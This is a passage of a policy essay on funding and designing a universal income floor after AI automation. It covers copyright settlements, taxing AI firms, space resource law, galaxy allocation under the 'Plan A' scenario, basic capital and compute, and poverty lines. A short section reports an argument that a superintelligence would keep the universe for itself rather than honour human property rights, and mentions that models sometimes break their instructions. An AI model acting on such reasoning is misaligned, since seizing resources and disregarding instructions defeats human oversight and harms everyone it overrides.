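Contributing to something does not usually entitle a person to a lasting share of the income from it. A teacher who teaches a future surgeon to read receives a salary and has no claim to a percentage of the surgeon's income. The comparison is imperfect because the teacher agreed to the salary, whereas most people whose writing was used to train AI never agreed to any terms. But this seems to be a reason to pay them what they would have accepted, which could be a single fee.

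Copyright law has so far produced fees for people who own rights in particular works. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles. Divided among everyone on Earth, the settlement would be about 19 cents per person. Such payments are a poor basis for a universal floor because they leave out babies, people who never wrote anything online, and speakers of languages that hardly appear in the training data.

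The argument from inheritance applies to these people. Nobody alive invented writing, algebra or the scientific method, so nobody has a better claim to them than anyone else. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 2000 that shared knowledge and institutions account for at least 90% of income in rich countries, and that there was a moral case for taxing income accordingly. In the model country, 90% of output after the transition would be $54 trillion, or $540,000 per person.

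One objection to charging people for using shared knowledge is that knowledge does not run out. An engineer who uses algebra leaves enough and as good for everybody else, so on Locke's view she owes nothing. This objection is good for ideas that remain free to all, but weaker when a company uses patents or trade secrets to stop others from using what it has built on those ideas.

Another problem with Simon's figure is that if 90% of income comes from shared knowledge, this is as true of a nurse's wages as of an AI company's profits. Fried's complaint that such arguments have no logical stopping point applies again. It is also unclear how to divide credit between knowledge and the people who use it, since neither produces much without the other. The inheritance argument seems most useful as a reason for taxing income from AI, because it weakens the claim that the owners made everything themselves,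 but it doesn't determine what the tax rate should be.

### AI firms and their hardware

Produced capital is by far the largest pool in the model country, but because people made it, most left-libertarians would not count it as common property. Investors may also stop paying for data centres if capital is treated as common property and the public takes the returns.

How much a public share discourages investment depends on how the public takes it. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion on a new kind of AI. Nine lose everything, and the tenth ends up worth $120 billion, so each $10 billion invested returns $12 billion on average. If the government takes half of the winner's $110 billion gain, the average return drops to $6.5 billion, and investors should expect to lose money. If it also refunds half of the losers' losses, the average return is $11 billion, and investing is still profitable.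 In effect, the public has put up half the money and received half the profit.

The effect on investment also depends on the size of the claim. A $30,000 floor would take less than 7% of the income from produced capital in the model country. Many governments already tax company profits at higher rates, so a floor of this size would probably not deter investors. Dividing all of that income equally, at $450,000 per head, would leave them no reason to invest.

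The other objection is that engineers worked hard to build these systems and investors risked their savings, so it seems unfair to treat them like people who found an oil well. This is a strong reason to reward them, but it doesn't settle how much they deserve. A company that builds a powerful system six months before a competitor has given the world that system six months early. According to *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the winner of the race to superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) is unlikely to have much of a lead. If that is right, the winner's profits could greatly exceed what the world gained from its being first. It is also harder to argue that owners deserve the profits once machines do the work and the owners have inherited their shares.

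Most countries have no leading AI company to tax. In the scenario *Plan A*, the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly and together, and other countries accept their rules in return for access to the systems and a share of the wealth. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this generosity is not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI. People in those countries would therefore have a floor only as long as the US and Chinese governments chose to pay for it.

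### What space law allows

Nobody owns the Moon or the asteroids, so a government that wanted to share them would have no existing owners to compensate. The resources in space are also enormous. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim any part of space as their territory, either by declaring sovereignty or by occupying it. It also says they must explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, but sets up no fund and requires no payment. Countries must supervise their companies' activities in space, and whoever launches an object continues to own it. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) points out that these last two rules let countries extend their jurisdiction into space even though they cannot extend their territory. For instance, a country could not annex a lunar crater,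 but its laws would apply inside a base that its citizens built there.

A 2015 American law allows citizens to own, use and sell resources they extract from an asteroid or the Moon, but disclaims American sovereignty over either. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The comparison is weaker for the ice in a few lunar craters, because a company that removed all the ice from a crater would take most of the crater's value, much like the person in Nozick's example who owns the only waterhole in a desert.

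A separate treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and provides for sharing their benefits fairly. It would be a better legal basis for a resource floor, but none of the three countries that have launched people into orbit has ratified it.

Whether space is a commons remains disputed. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2026) describes it as a finite resource and a "global commons" that needs new international rules. *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (White House, 2026), proclaimed on 3 November, calls space "the province of all humans" and declares it open to permanent settlement by American citizens. In Smith's *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”* (2026), former official Scott Pace says the "province" phrase is consistent with the Outer Space Treaty but does not legally make space a commons.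 People who agree that space belongs to everyone in some way can evidently still disagree about whether anyone who mines it owes the others money.

Kogelmann and Ogden's argument for weak limits is more relevant to unclaimed resources like these than to land on Earth, but it assumes that early claimants improve what they take. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a race in which settlers burn up resources to send ever faster probes so that they arrive before anyone else. It is uncertain how much they could waste this way. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about who governs space, to keep options open. But if companies are already mining, delay makes sharing harder, since each year creates more owners who will resist it.

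### AI 2040's plan for the galaxies

The Space Governance Plan, a supplement to *Plan A*, proposes a way to divide space after superintelligence arrives, which happens in 2040 in the scenario. The AI Futures Project lists it under speculative analysis. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the team kept the subject out of the main text because discussing which kind of auction to use for galaxies might put off officials in Washington.

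Under the plan, everyone receives tickets to a share of the resources in space. One commenter on the announcement *AI 2040 Plan A* puts each person's expected share at one ten-billionth of everything humanity can reach. With about 20 billion galaxies within reach, that would be about two galaxies each.

People may sell their claims. The supplement discusses a waiting period before they can sell, but describes even this as somewhat paternalistic. It also suggests releasing the resources gradually, with 10% at the start, 10% after a century and 10% after a thousand years. Another 10% might go to people who had behaved altruistically. In the scenario's epilogue, rich people buy other people's galaxies, so wealth from before the transition turns into permanent ownership of much of the universe, although everyone else is still rich by the standards of 2026.

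Some rights, including bans on slavery and torture, apply everywhere, whoever owns the galaxy. According to the supplement, it may take an advanced AI to work out exactly what these bans cover. Readers disagree about whether such rules would be enough. One objects to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. Another answers that the main alternative is a war of ideas over the whole future, and that agreeing to tolerate each other has usually worked better.

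How concentrated ownership would become depends on the price people accept for their galaxies. Suppose all the assets on Earth are worth $500 trillion. At $25,000 per galaxy, those assets could buy all 20 billion galaxies, and someone with $10 billion could buy 400,000. At $1 million per galaxy, all the assets together could buy only 2.5% of them. The reader who estimated the size of a share similarly doubts that there is enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. That is plausible if people understand what they own, but less so if they need money now and expect nothing from a distant galaxy in their lifetime. The second situation seems more likely for anyone without an adequate floor on Earth.

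### Shares that nobody can sell

A critic of the plan argues that even a very rich lower class would lose a great deal. More money soon stops making a house much better, but more energy could keep a mind running for longer. If a person's mind uses power *P* and they own usable energy *E*, they can go on living for

$$T = \frac{E}{P}$$

Someone with a thousand galaxies could then live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. On this view, most people would die far earlier than necessary under the plan because of how wealth happened to be distributed when AI arrived.

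The argument assumes that energy will be the limit on people's lives and that an extra billion years is worth about as much as the billion before. Crisp, who thinks eighty good years are enough for anyone, would reject the second assumption. But it is hard to say why someone who still enjoys life and wants to go on living has had enough of it. The argument therefore challenges the idea that inequality is harmless once everyone is above a high threshold.

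The critic also worries about what people will do before the transition. If they believe that what they own on a certain date will determine their position forever, they have a strong reason to take reckless risks and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. The plan acknowledges this danger when bargaining power decides who gets what.

One remedy would be to ban all sales of shares, including indirect ones such as using a share as security for a loan or leasing it for a thousand years. Most countries already ban the sale of organs, and Americans cannot sign away their future Social Security benefits.

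The critic warns of what happened in Russia after the fall of the Soviet Union. From 1992, the government gave citizens vouchers exchangeable for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they had little idea what the vouchers were worth and high inflation made cash urgent. Within a decade, a small group controlled much of the economy. But part of this concentration came from auctions in 1995 and 1996, when the state handed large stakes in oil and metal companies to well-connected bankers with little competition. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped that. The example supports limits on sales, but it also shows that a government has to protect whatever it has not yet distributed.

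A ban on selling shares also has drawbacks. Someone who doesn't care about distant stars might reasonably prefer a better home on Earth, and a seriously ill person might need the money immediately. A compromise would be to let people sell a few years of income from their share but never the share itself. For a resource floor, this seems better than free sale, because a minimum that people can permanently sell is no longer guaranteed. The case for a ban is weaker for anything they own above the floor.

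The critic's other remedy is to leave most of space unallocated. People could divide everything within 1,000 light-years now and decide later about each further shell of the same thickness. If stars were evenly spread, the first shell would hold seven times as many as the initial region and the second nineteen times as many, so the early decisions would cover only a tiny part of the total. People could also correct mistakes between rounds. But they would have to stop anyone from copying themselves to collect extra shares, and stop early winners from using their resources to dominate later rounds.

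None of these distant claims could support anyone soon, because even the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away. A floor that pays for food and rent in the first years after the transition needs money from sources on or near Earth.

### Would property rights survive?

*On Owning Galaxies*, a 2026 essay by Simon Lermen, dismisses attempts to decide how space should be shared. Lermen thinks it is unimaginative to expect company shares to become exchangeable for moons and galaxies. He argues that a superintelligence able to keep the universe for itself would have little reason to give it to the less capable species that built it, especially if that species might later replace it.

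People who still think the question is worth planning for reply that AI may keep following its developers' written instructions, which currently tell it to serve users and respect the law. Governments and companies could then continue in a recognisable form, and money would keep its value partly because the people in charge have plenty of it. This is possible, but models still sometimes break their instructions, and companies would have to solve that problem. Even then, whoever could rewrite the instructions might ignore both shareholders and ticket holders.

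The enforcement objection applies to every candidate pool, because a land tax is also worthless if nobody can collect it. It is strongest for space, where no existing court or police force could act. Forethought explains that news of a conquest might take millions of years to reach the neighbouring galaxies, so punishing offenders afterwards would be useless. The Space Governance Plan suggests that every probe carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stop settlers from seizing resources that belong to others.

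To do this, the nightwatchman would need to be more powerful than everyone in its colony and to watch at least the large industrial sites. A fault shared by all the nightwatchmen could put every colony at risk, but building them differently would make it more likely that one fails. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without a strong guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

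## Choosing the form: cash, services, capital or computing power

With $3 trillion a year, the model country's government could send every inhabitant $30,000. It could also run free clinics and housing, buy shares for people, or give them time on AI computers. The best form depends partly on what a floor should guarantee.

### Resources, welfare or capabilities

In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist Amartya Sen asked what people who believe in equality should want to equalise. One answer is resources, such as income, and another is welfare, meaning how happy or satisfied people are. Sen's own answer is capabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* defines as people's "real opportunities to do and be what they have reason to value".

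Suppose two people in the model country each receive $30,000 a year and have no other income. One uses a wheelchair and spends $18,000 of it on a carer and adapted transport, which leaves her $12,000 for everything else. Otsuka rejected equal amounts because of this kind of inequality.

Happiness is not a reliable guide to what a person needs. A rule that maximised total happiness would send each dollar to whoever enjoys it most. If someone had to spend so much of her money on getting around that she enjoyed each dollar less than her neighbour did, she would receive less. A rule that equalised happiness would avoid this, but would give her nothing extra if she happened to be cheerful. Sen therefore looks at whether people can do certain basic things, such as move about, eat properly and take part in the life of their community.

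The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin keeps resources as the standard but counts a person's physical and mental powers among them. He would compensate disabled people at the level of disability insurance people would buy if they all faced the same risk and had the same money. If this compensation came to $18,000 a year for each of five million people in the model country, it would cost $90 billion a year, or 0.15% of output.

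This is a good reply where money can solve the problem, but a cash supplement won't get a wheelchair user into a railway station that only has steps. Anyone who makes this reply also concedes much to Sen, because officials need to ask what a disabled person can and cannot do in order to set a sensible supplement. Asking is especially important when prices change. If, after the transition, the price of a wheelchair falls from $5,000 to $500 while the extra rent for a carer's room rises from $3,000 to $30,000 a year, a supplement based on the old prices would cover the wheelchair but not the room.

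Cohen, in *Equality of What?*, prefers "equality of access to advantage", where advantage includes welfare as well as resources. This covers some cases that capabilities miss. For example, a man who can climb stairs but is in agony afterwards has the capability, but his pain is still a reason to help him. For a floor, it seems most workable to provide resources and use capabilities to check whether they are enough.

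### Five forms of floor

| Form | What a person holds | What they may do with it | Who can take it away | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A claim to the next payment | Spend it, save it or give it away | The legislature | Prices rise faster than the payment |
| Basic services | A right to use homes, clinics and transport | Use them, but usually not sell them | The legislature, or the agency in charge | Quality falls, or the service does not suit the person |
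| Basic capital | Shares in their own name | Collect dividends and perhaps vote, but usually not sell | The legislature, by seizing shares | Returns fall, or people find ways to sell |
| Public wealth fund | A citizen's claim on whatever the fund pays out | Spend the dividend or use the services it pays for | The government of the day | Politicians spend the money on something else |
| Basic compute | The use of some AI hardware | Run AI systems, or sell or donate the time | Whoever operates the data centre | Computing power becomes cheap |

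### Cash and services

Cash suits people whose needs officials cannot easily see. Weeks points out in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that they can spend it on rent, groceries, or a campaign against the people whose taxes paid for it. In a study by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours less a week and spent more on healthcare and education. Their well-being improved, but the gain had faded by the second year. Growiec and colleagues report that such experiments generally find little effect on how much people work, though no country has adopted a permanent basic income.

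Whether cash discourages work hardly matters once production no longer needs workers. Its effect on rents matters much more. If everyone receives the same extra cash and the number of homes stays the same, people bid against each other and landlords collect much of the money. A trial with 1,000 people is too small to reveal this effect. Business Insider concluded from the OpenResearch study that cash alone could not solve problems such as the high cost of housing. A commenter in the forum thread *Sam Altman's basic income study is out* called this absurd, because people can use cash to pay for housing. That objection holds for a single recipient, but not when everyone has the same extra cash to bid for the same homes.

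A right to a home protects people from this. A room that used to rent for $6,000 a year in the model country rents for $60,000 after the transition, twice the cash floor. If the government had promised everyone a room, it would have to cover the increase. Renting all 100 million rooms would cost $6 trillion, or 10% of output, the same share as before the transition. It would cost less if the government already owned the buildings.

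The blog Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI has a new plan to replace UBI* (2026) argues that workers need healthcare, fresh food and housing that do not depend on the stock market. It says most wealthy democracies already provide this baseline, but even the Nordic countries do not currently provide food and housing as universal public services (Trammell and Ho, *Controlling the capital after AGI*, 2026). A promise of services is also easier to break quietly than a promise of cash. A housing agency can offer smaller rooms further from the city and still say that everyone is housed, whereas anyone can see that a payment has fallen from $30,000 to $25,000.

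### Control over capital

Trammell and Ho think that most proposals for sharing wealth after full automation differ mainly in how much control they give people over capital. Under a basic income, people have control only by voting for governments that tax and regulate companies. A public wealth fund also lets the state vote as a shareholder and receive dividends even if a company moves abroad. Basic capital gives these powers to individuals. This ranking is rough, because a democratic fund that votes a large block of shares might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders would.

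They care about control because a basic income may not last once states no longer need people's work, a worry Drago and Laine share. Trammell and Ho add that literacy and city life, which made workers more useful after the Industrial Revolution, also made it easier for them to organise and strike, a power people would lose without jobs.

Trammell and Ho suspect that this argument is too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour is not worth much, including destitute, disabled and especially elderly people. Rich citizens keep paying for this because each expects the others to support a legal system that punishes tax evasion. The transfers can continue as long as this expectation holds. But by the same logic, robot owners could keep everyone alive through charity if each made donations a condition of doing business with the others. Nobody proposes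 relying on that, since the owners could end it by renegotiating.

The example of pensioners is encouraging, but it may not carry over well to a fully automated economy. Pensioners used to work, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so the people who pay for pensions have a personal interest in keeping them. In such an economy, a small group of owners might pay for almost everyone else and never expect to need the money themselves. But almost all voters would be recipients, which should help as long as votes influence policy.

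At the far end of their ranking, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen valuable machinery with a kill switch, so that people could shut it down as workers go on strike. They acknowledge that this could be extremely dangerous if done badly. A shutdown might also be a weak threat. A $30,000 floor takes one fifteenth of the $45 trillion that produced capital earns in the model country. If citizens owned that share of the machines and switched them off, the rest could keep running, and the citizens would lose their own income. The threat would be stronger if their share included something indispensable, such as the power stations.

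Norway's public wealth fund is a milder way to give citizens control. According to Weeks, it is worth roughly $2 trillion and owns about 1.5% of every listed company in the world. That is around $350,000 per Norwegian, but individuals own none of it. Parliament sets the fund's rules, and the payouts go to public services. Weeks writes that no court or corporate restructuring can take away the public's claim, but a parliament could. Alaska's legislators have shrunk their state's dividend while its fund stayed large.

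### Why not let people buy their own shares?

If owning capital makes people secure, the government could give them cash and let them decide how much capital to buy. Trammell and Ho compare the choice between cash and capital to the old debate over whether to give poor people money or food stamps, and offer three reasons why a government might provide capital directly.

People may save too little, or invest badly, because they are used to living on wages and trust the state to look after them. But even a careful saver in the model country who invests $3,000 of their $30,000 every year at a return of 5% would take about 49 years to build up the $600,000 needed to produce an income equal to the floor. A government could cut the payments at any point before then.

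If a few owners control the machines, they might use their wealth to dominate everyone else, so each person who holds some capital also helps to protect their neighbours. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' belief that widespread gun ownership protects even people without guns. Someone who buys voting shares gets only a tiny part of this benefit, so they will probably buy too few.

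Finally, large investors have advantages over small ones. Some private companies accept money only from large investors, and one fund can study how to vote its shares on behalf of millions of people. These advantages favor a public wealth fund. But the worry about domination supports individual shares at least as strongly as it supports a public fund, because a government that controls one enormous fund also concentrates power.

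### A stake that grows with the economy

Growiec and colleagues argue that basic capital has an advantage over cash because people with a right to a fixed share of capital income receive more as the capital stock grows, without a new law to raise the payment. With a tax-funded basic income, the owners who pay for it have a reason to lobby for it to grow more slowly than their profits.

In the model country, one fifteenth of the income from produced capital comes to $1,400 per person before the transition and $30,000 afterwards. The share is small compared with average wages of $36,000 before the transition, but it matters far more once many people have no wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe this as insurance against uncertainty about how far or how fast AI will advance. If AI stalls, the returns are modest but people still have jobs, whereas if AI transforms the economy, the returns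 are likely to rise just as tax revenue from labour falls.

This automatic growth has a cost that is easy to overlook. If people spend all the income from their shares while other owners reinvest theirs, the people's part of the capital stock shrinks. To keep pace, the scheme can pay out only

$$\text{annual payment} = (r - g)\,k$$

where *k* is the value of each person's holding, *r* is the rate of return and *g* is the growth rate of the whole capital stock. With a return of 5% and growth of 3%, a holding of $600,000 can pay only $12,000 a year. A payment of $30,000 requires $1.5 million per person, which is a sixth of all produced capital in the model country instead of a fifteenth. A government could instead give people a permanent right to one fifteenth of all capital income, whatever they spend. But then the other owners would have to pay for all new investment, which makes the scheme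 look much more like a tax.

A share of capital income can also fall. If profits halve, the $30,000 becomes $15,000. The blog post *Public wealth fund means citizens still ride AI's boom bust* sums up the objection as "a stake is not the same thing as a floor". To turn basic capital into a floor, a government would have to top up the payment in bad years or hold back some of the income in good ones.

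A broad index fund seems much safer than the shares in AI companies that some proposals would give people. If hardware becomes the bottleneck, as Growiec and colleagues expect, people who owned only software companies could lose their floor.

### Why people should not sell their holdings

Growiec and colleagues say that basic capital holdings should not be "transferable or accumulable", because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. The argument against letting people sell their claims to distant galaxies is stronger for basic capital, since people need this income to live. If one in twenty of the remaining holders sold each year, probably starting with the poorest, half the population would have no holdings left within 14 years.

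The economist John Roemer designed a scheme along these lines in 1994. Citizens would receive coupons that they could exchange for shares in mutual funds, but never for cash, and their holdings would return to the state when they died. People could choose among investments but not spend the principal. As with the space claims, a ban on cashing out would have to cover loans against the holdings. Trammell and Ho mention similar limits on borrowing against a basic income.

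A ban on selling shares takes away some of what people like about capital. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, argue that a single transfer of wealth can benefit several generations. They praise the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans. Veterans could put the money into a house or a shop, but people can't do that with shares they aren't allowed to sell. Singapore's compulsory savings fund is a compromise. According to Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, its members can withdraw money after age 55 for retirement, education or health.

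Singapore's fund also depends on contributions from workers and their employers, as Australia's pension savings do, so neither could support people who never have a job. A scheme that relied on voluntary saving couldn't support them either, because half of Americans have less than $500 in savings, according to a survey that Berggruen and Gardels cite. Someone else has to supply the capital, and Huang and Manning think governments should start early because the owners of an automated economy may be powerful enough to refuse later.

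### Universal basic compute

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested "universal basic compute" as a possible successor to basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind GPT-7, then a hypothetical model. According to TechSpot, Altman said people could use their share, resell it, or donate it to cancer research. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes his reason: "You own like part of the productivity."

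By July 2025 Altman was talking about "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". Moneywise's *Sam Altman wants ‘universal extreme wealth’ for all Americans* describes his example, which divides up tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. If the world's AI produced 20 quintillion tokens a year, 12 quintillion would go to the market and 8 quintillion would be split among the world's 8 billion people. Each person would get a billion tokens, although Altman said a trillion. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million, a billion tokens would be worth $1,000 a year, and at 10 cents only $100. In 2026 Altman said he no longer believed in basic income as much as he once had, and proposed collective ownership of compute, equities or something else.

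These versions differ in an important way, because "a slice" could mean a particular chip, a fixed amount of computing, or a fixed fraction of all computing. Suppose each person in the model country receives a fixed amount that is worth $30,000 a year at first, and its price halves every two years. After *t* years it is worth

$$V(t) = 30{,}000 \times 2^{-t/2}$$

dollars, which comes to about $940 after ten years. The person can still run exactly the same programs, but cannot pay the rent by selling the time. A fixed fraction does not have this problem. If all the computers in the country earn $9 trillion a year, a third of that is $30,000 per person, however cheap each calculation becomes. The fraction loses value only if total spending on computing falls.

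A particular chip is harder to value. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months and lowers the price of older ones. New chips also do more work with the same electricity, so an old chip wastes power that a better one could use. Used H100s, Nvidia chips launched in 2022, have lost about 85% of their peak price, according to the marketstack newsletter's *Selling ice, pricing time*.

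Rents can rise even as resale prices fall. The notes in *GPU and Compute Economics* record that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 to $2.35 within six months, even though newer chips were on sale. Stephen Balaban, the technology chief of the cloud company Lambda, attributes such increases to high demand in an interview quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*. Rent depends on how scarce chips are today, while a resale price depends on all the rent a buyer expects before the chip is no longer worth running. Someone living off an old chip might therefore have a good income this year from a chip that would sell for very little.

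### If everyone sold at once

At $2.35 an hour, an H100 earns about $20,600 a year before electricity and other costs. Adding 100 million chips, one for each inhabitant of the model country, would change that price, so we can't conclude from this figure that a chip each would provide most of a $30,000 floor.

What buyers would pay depends first on where the computing power comes from. If the government takes over a third of the time on existing computers and people sell all of it back, the market has as much computing power as before, and the price need not change. If the government builds new data centres, the supply grows. Economists often write the effect as

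$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} = \left(\frac{Q_1}{Q_0}\right)^{-1/\varepsilon}$$

where *p* is the price, *Q* is the quantity, and ε measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. Suppose the programme doubles the supply, and each allotment would have been worth $30,000 at the old price. If buyers respond strongly (ε = 2), the allotment sells for about $21,200. If they respond weakly (ε = 0.5), it sells for $7,500.

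The price people get for their computing time also depends on the number of buyers. Unused computing time cannot be saved, so people cannot hold out for a better offer. Suppose using their own allotment is worth $2,000 to someone. With many companies bidding, they might receive the full market price, but a single buyer could offer $2,100 and they would still be better off accepting. According to BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets*, benchmark prices and futures contracts for chip rentals are already emerging. These could help people recognise a bad offer, but they could also make it easy to sell the next twenty years of an allotment at once, so a ban on permanent sales would have to cover futures.

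Altman also supports Worldcoin, now called World, which has given large numbers of people a tradable cryptocurrency in return for a scan of their irises. Its token has fallen from $11.82 in March 2024 to about $0.25, according to Coinlive, so tokens worth $50 at the peak would now be worth about a dollar. The fall shows how little protection people have if their floor is an asset with no guaranteed value, though it is a poor guide to the price of computing because nobody needs the token to run anything.

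If most people sell their allotments, basic compute is a basic income with an unpredictable payment and extra trading costs. Weeks writes, "You can't pay rent with compute." A simpler way to share the income would be to auction permits to build AI hardware and pay out the proceeds in cash. Growiec and colleagues treat this as equivalent to a tax on computers and robots combined with a basic income, but harder to evade because companies have to pay before they build.

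The better argument for an allotment of computing power is that people may need to use it themselves. In an automated economy, someone without access to AI might be unable to start a business, check a contract or challenge an official decision, even with enough money for food and rent. Huang and Manning suggest treating computing power as a public utility, with a basic allocation for every citizen. It would then be a basic service, and its value to a person would depend on who runs the data centre and whether they can cut off customers they dislike, rather than on the resale price.

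## Measuring how much is enough

Someone has to turn a sufficiency threshold into a number before a treasury can pay it out. Statisticians and governments have several ways of doing this, but they designed them all for economies in which most adults work and necessities cost real money. Only parts of each would apply to the model country after its transition.

### Three dollars a day

The best-known threshold is the World Bank's international poverty line, which defines extreme poverty. The Bank bases it on the poverty lines that governments set for their own countries, rather than deciding for itself what a person needs. In poor countries, these lines usually cover the cost of the food people actually eat plus an allowance for essentials such as clothing and shelter.

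To compare these lines, the Bank converts them into dollars at purchasing power parity, an exchange rate that reflects what money buys in each country. India's rate in 2021 was 20.09 rupees to the dollar, so $3.00 a day is about 60 rupees, according to Data For India's *The World Bank's estimates of poverty in India*. At the market exchange rate, $3.00 was more than 200 rupees.

The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains the last step. The Bank took the national poverty lines of 23 countries that had low-income status when they last set one, and found the median. This was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00.

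The previous figure was $2.15. New price data account for about 35 cents of the increase, and most of the other 50 cents comes from higher national lines. Better household surveys had picked up spending that older ones missed, such as meals eaten away from home, and governments raised their lines to match. The revision and new survey data raised the estimated number of extremely poor people in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million, although living conditions that year were the same under both estimates. The latest estimate, from the World Bank (2026), is 824 million people in 2024, or 10.1% of the world's population.

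The extreme poverty line is very low. The World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* puts it at $675 a month for a family of six in 2026 prices, which is $1,350 a year per person. Giving everyone in the model country that much would take 2.25% of its pre-transition output. The richest countries set their own lines at $30 or $40 a day, Our World in Data reports, and some researchers want a second global line ten or fifteen times higher than the present one. An article on the research blog GlobalDev proposes basing this upper line on a decent level of material well-being instead of subsistence.

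The World Bank economists reply that a $30 line would shift attention toward countries such as Slovakia and Hungary, which have the largest shares of people just below it. That is a good reason for a low line when aid is scarce, but it has little bearing on a rich country deciding what to guarantee its own inhabitants.

People will still need food, clothing and shelter when output is ten times higher, and it will be worth checking whether everyone has them. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that global consumption has risen 70% since 1990 with little improvement for the extremely poor. The Bank's method of setting its poverty line would be harder to keep using, because it relies on a median from low-income countries, and there would be none left if every country became rich. A single dollar figure would also be hard to interpret in a country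 where food costs almost nothing and rent has soared.

### Lines that follow other people's incomes

Rich countries often define poverty relative to the median income, the income of the person in the middle of the distribution. The World Bank cites the European Union's measure of poverty risk, which uses 60% of the median, and a UN development indicator, which uses 50%.

A relative line rises with median income, so it won't keep up with a growing economy if the median person gains nothing from automation. If the median person in the model country lives on the average wage alone, their income falls from $36,000 to $30,000 while output rises tenfold. A line set at 60% of the median then falls from $21,600 to $18,000.

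A poverty line set at 60% of median income becomes circular if most people live on the floor. Suppose 60 million of the 100 million inhabitants have no income except a floor of $30,000. The median is then $30,000, the poverty line is $18,000, and the poverty rate is zero. If parliament cuts the floor to $10,000, the line drops to $6,000 and the poverty rate is still zero. Statisticians could use the mean instead, but half of output per head would be $300,000, which would measure the gap between most people and the owners more than need.

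Purely relative lines have a different fault in poor countries. If everyone's income doubles, the line doubles too, and just as many people count as poor even though they may now have enough to eat. In 2018 the Bank therefore introduced a "weakly relative" measure, the societal poverty line, which rises with the median but less than proportionally. In 2017 prices, the World Bank gives the formula as

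$$\text{line} = \max(\$2.15,\; \$1.15 + 0.5\,m)$$

where *m* is a country's median daily income or consumption. The line can never fall below $2.15, which was the extreme poverty line in those prices. Above that, it consists of a fixed $1.15 plus half the median. A country with a median of $4 has a line of $3.15, or 79% of the median, while a median of $40 gives $21.15, or 53%. In 2019, 27% of the world's population were below the societal line for their own country.

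For a rich country, the formula is almost the same as a line at half the median, so it has the same problem if most people live on the floor. Its useful part is the $2.15 minimum, which a government could replace with the full cost of what people need, while keeping the relative part for when ordinary incomes rise. The government would have little reason to keep the other two numbers, because economists chose them to fit the poverty lines that countries set today.

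### What the public thinks people need

To set Britain's Minimum Income Standard, researchers at Loughborough University ask groups of ordinary people to list what someone needs to live with dignity and take part in society, then work out what it costs. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026) describes the latest round, in which 13 groups of seven to nine people reviewed lists that earlier groups had drawn up from scratch in 2024. A group could change an item only if its members gave a clear reason and reached a consensus. Specialists advised on nutrition and home energy.

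A single working-age adult needs £483 a week, about £25,000 a year, and has to earn £31,500 before tax to afford it. The weekly budget includes £137 for rent, £80 for food and £64 for social and cultural life. The groups allow for a week's holiday in Britain and a monthly haircut. In 2026 they added a £5.99 monthly streaming subscription to the budget for working-age adults without children, and one woman in Norwich said she had felt left out because she had never seen *Stranger Things*.

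The most expensive change was to housing. Earlier groups had assumed that pensioners and families would rent social housing, which is cheaper than private housing. The 2026 groups still thought social housing was good enough, but decided that most people could not expect to get it within a reasonable time. Budgeting for private rent instead adds about £5,000 a year to what a single pensioner needs. The minimum rose because the cheaper way of meeting the same need was no longer available, and a government could lower it again by building homes.

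This procedure would work in an economy of almost any size, because people could meet and argue about a new list. They would remove some items. A lone parent with two young children needs £1,138 a week, of which £272 pays for childcare, mainly so the parent can work full time. Most of that cost would disappear in an economy without jobs, though some parents would want nurseries anyway.

Groups may find it harder to reach consensus when ordinary life is changing fast, because they rely on a shared idea of what is normal. Researchers rebuild the lists only every four years. The groups also have no obvious point at which to stop adding things that cost almost nothing, which could matter a great deal for space and land, though it hardly matters for songs or shirts.

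### Counting hardships instead of money

Other measures do without prices. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, published by the UN Development Programme and the University of Oxford, records whether households lack particular things. It builds on Sen's idea of capabilities. Health, education and standard of living each carry a third of the weight. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) gives a weight of 1/6 to each of two health indicators, undernourishment and the recent death of a child, and to each of two schooling indicators. Six living conditions, including electricity, clean water and cooking fuel, count for 1/18 each. A household's score is

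$$c = \sum_j w_j d_j$$

where *w* is the weight of each indicator and *d* is 1 if the household lacks the thing in question and 0 if it does not. A household is poor if its score is at least 1/3.

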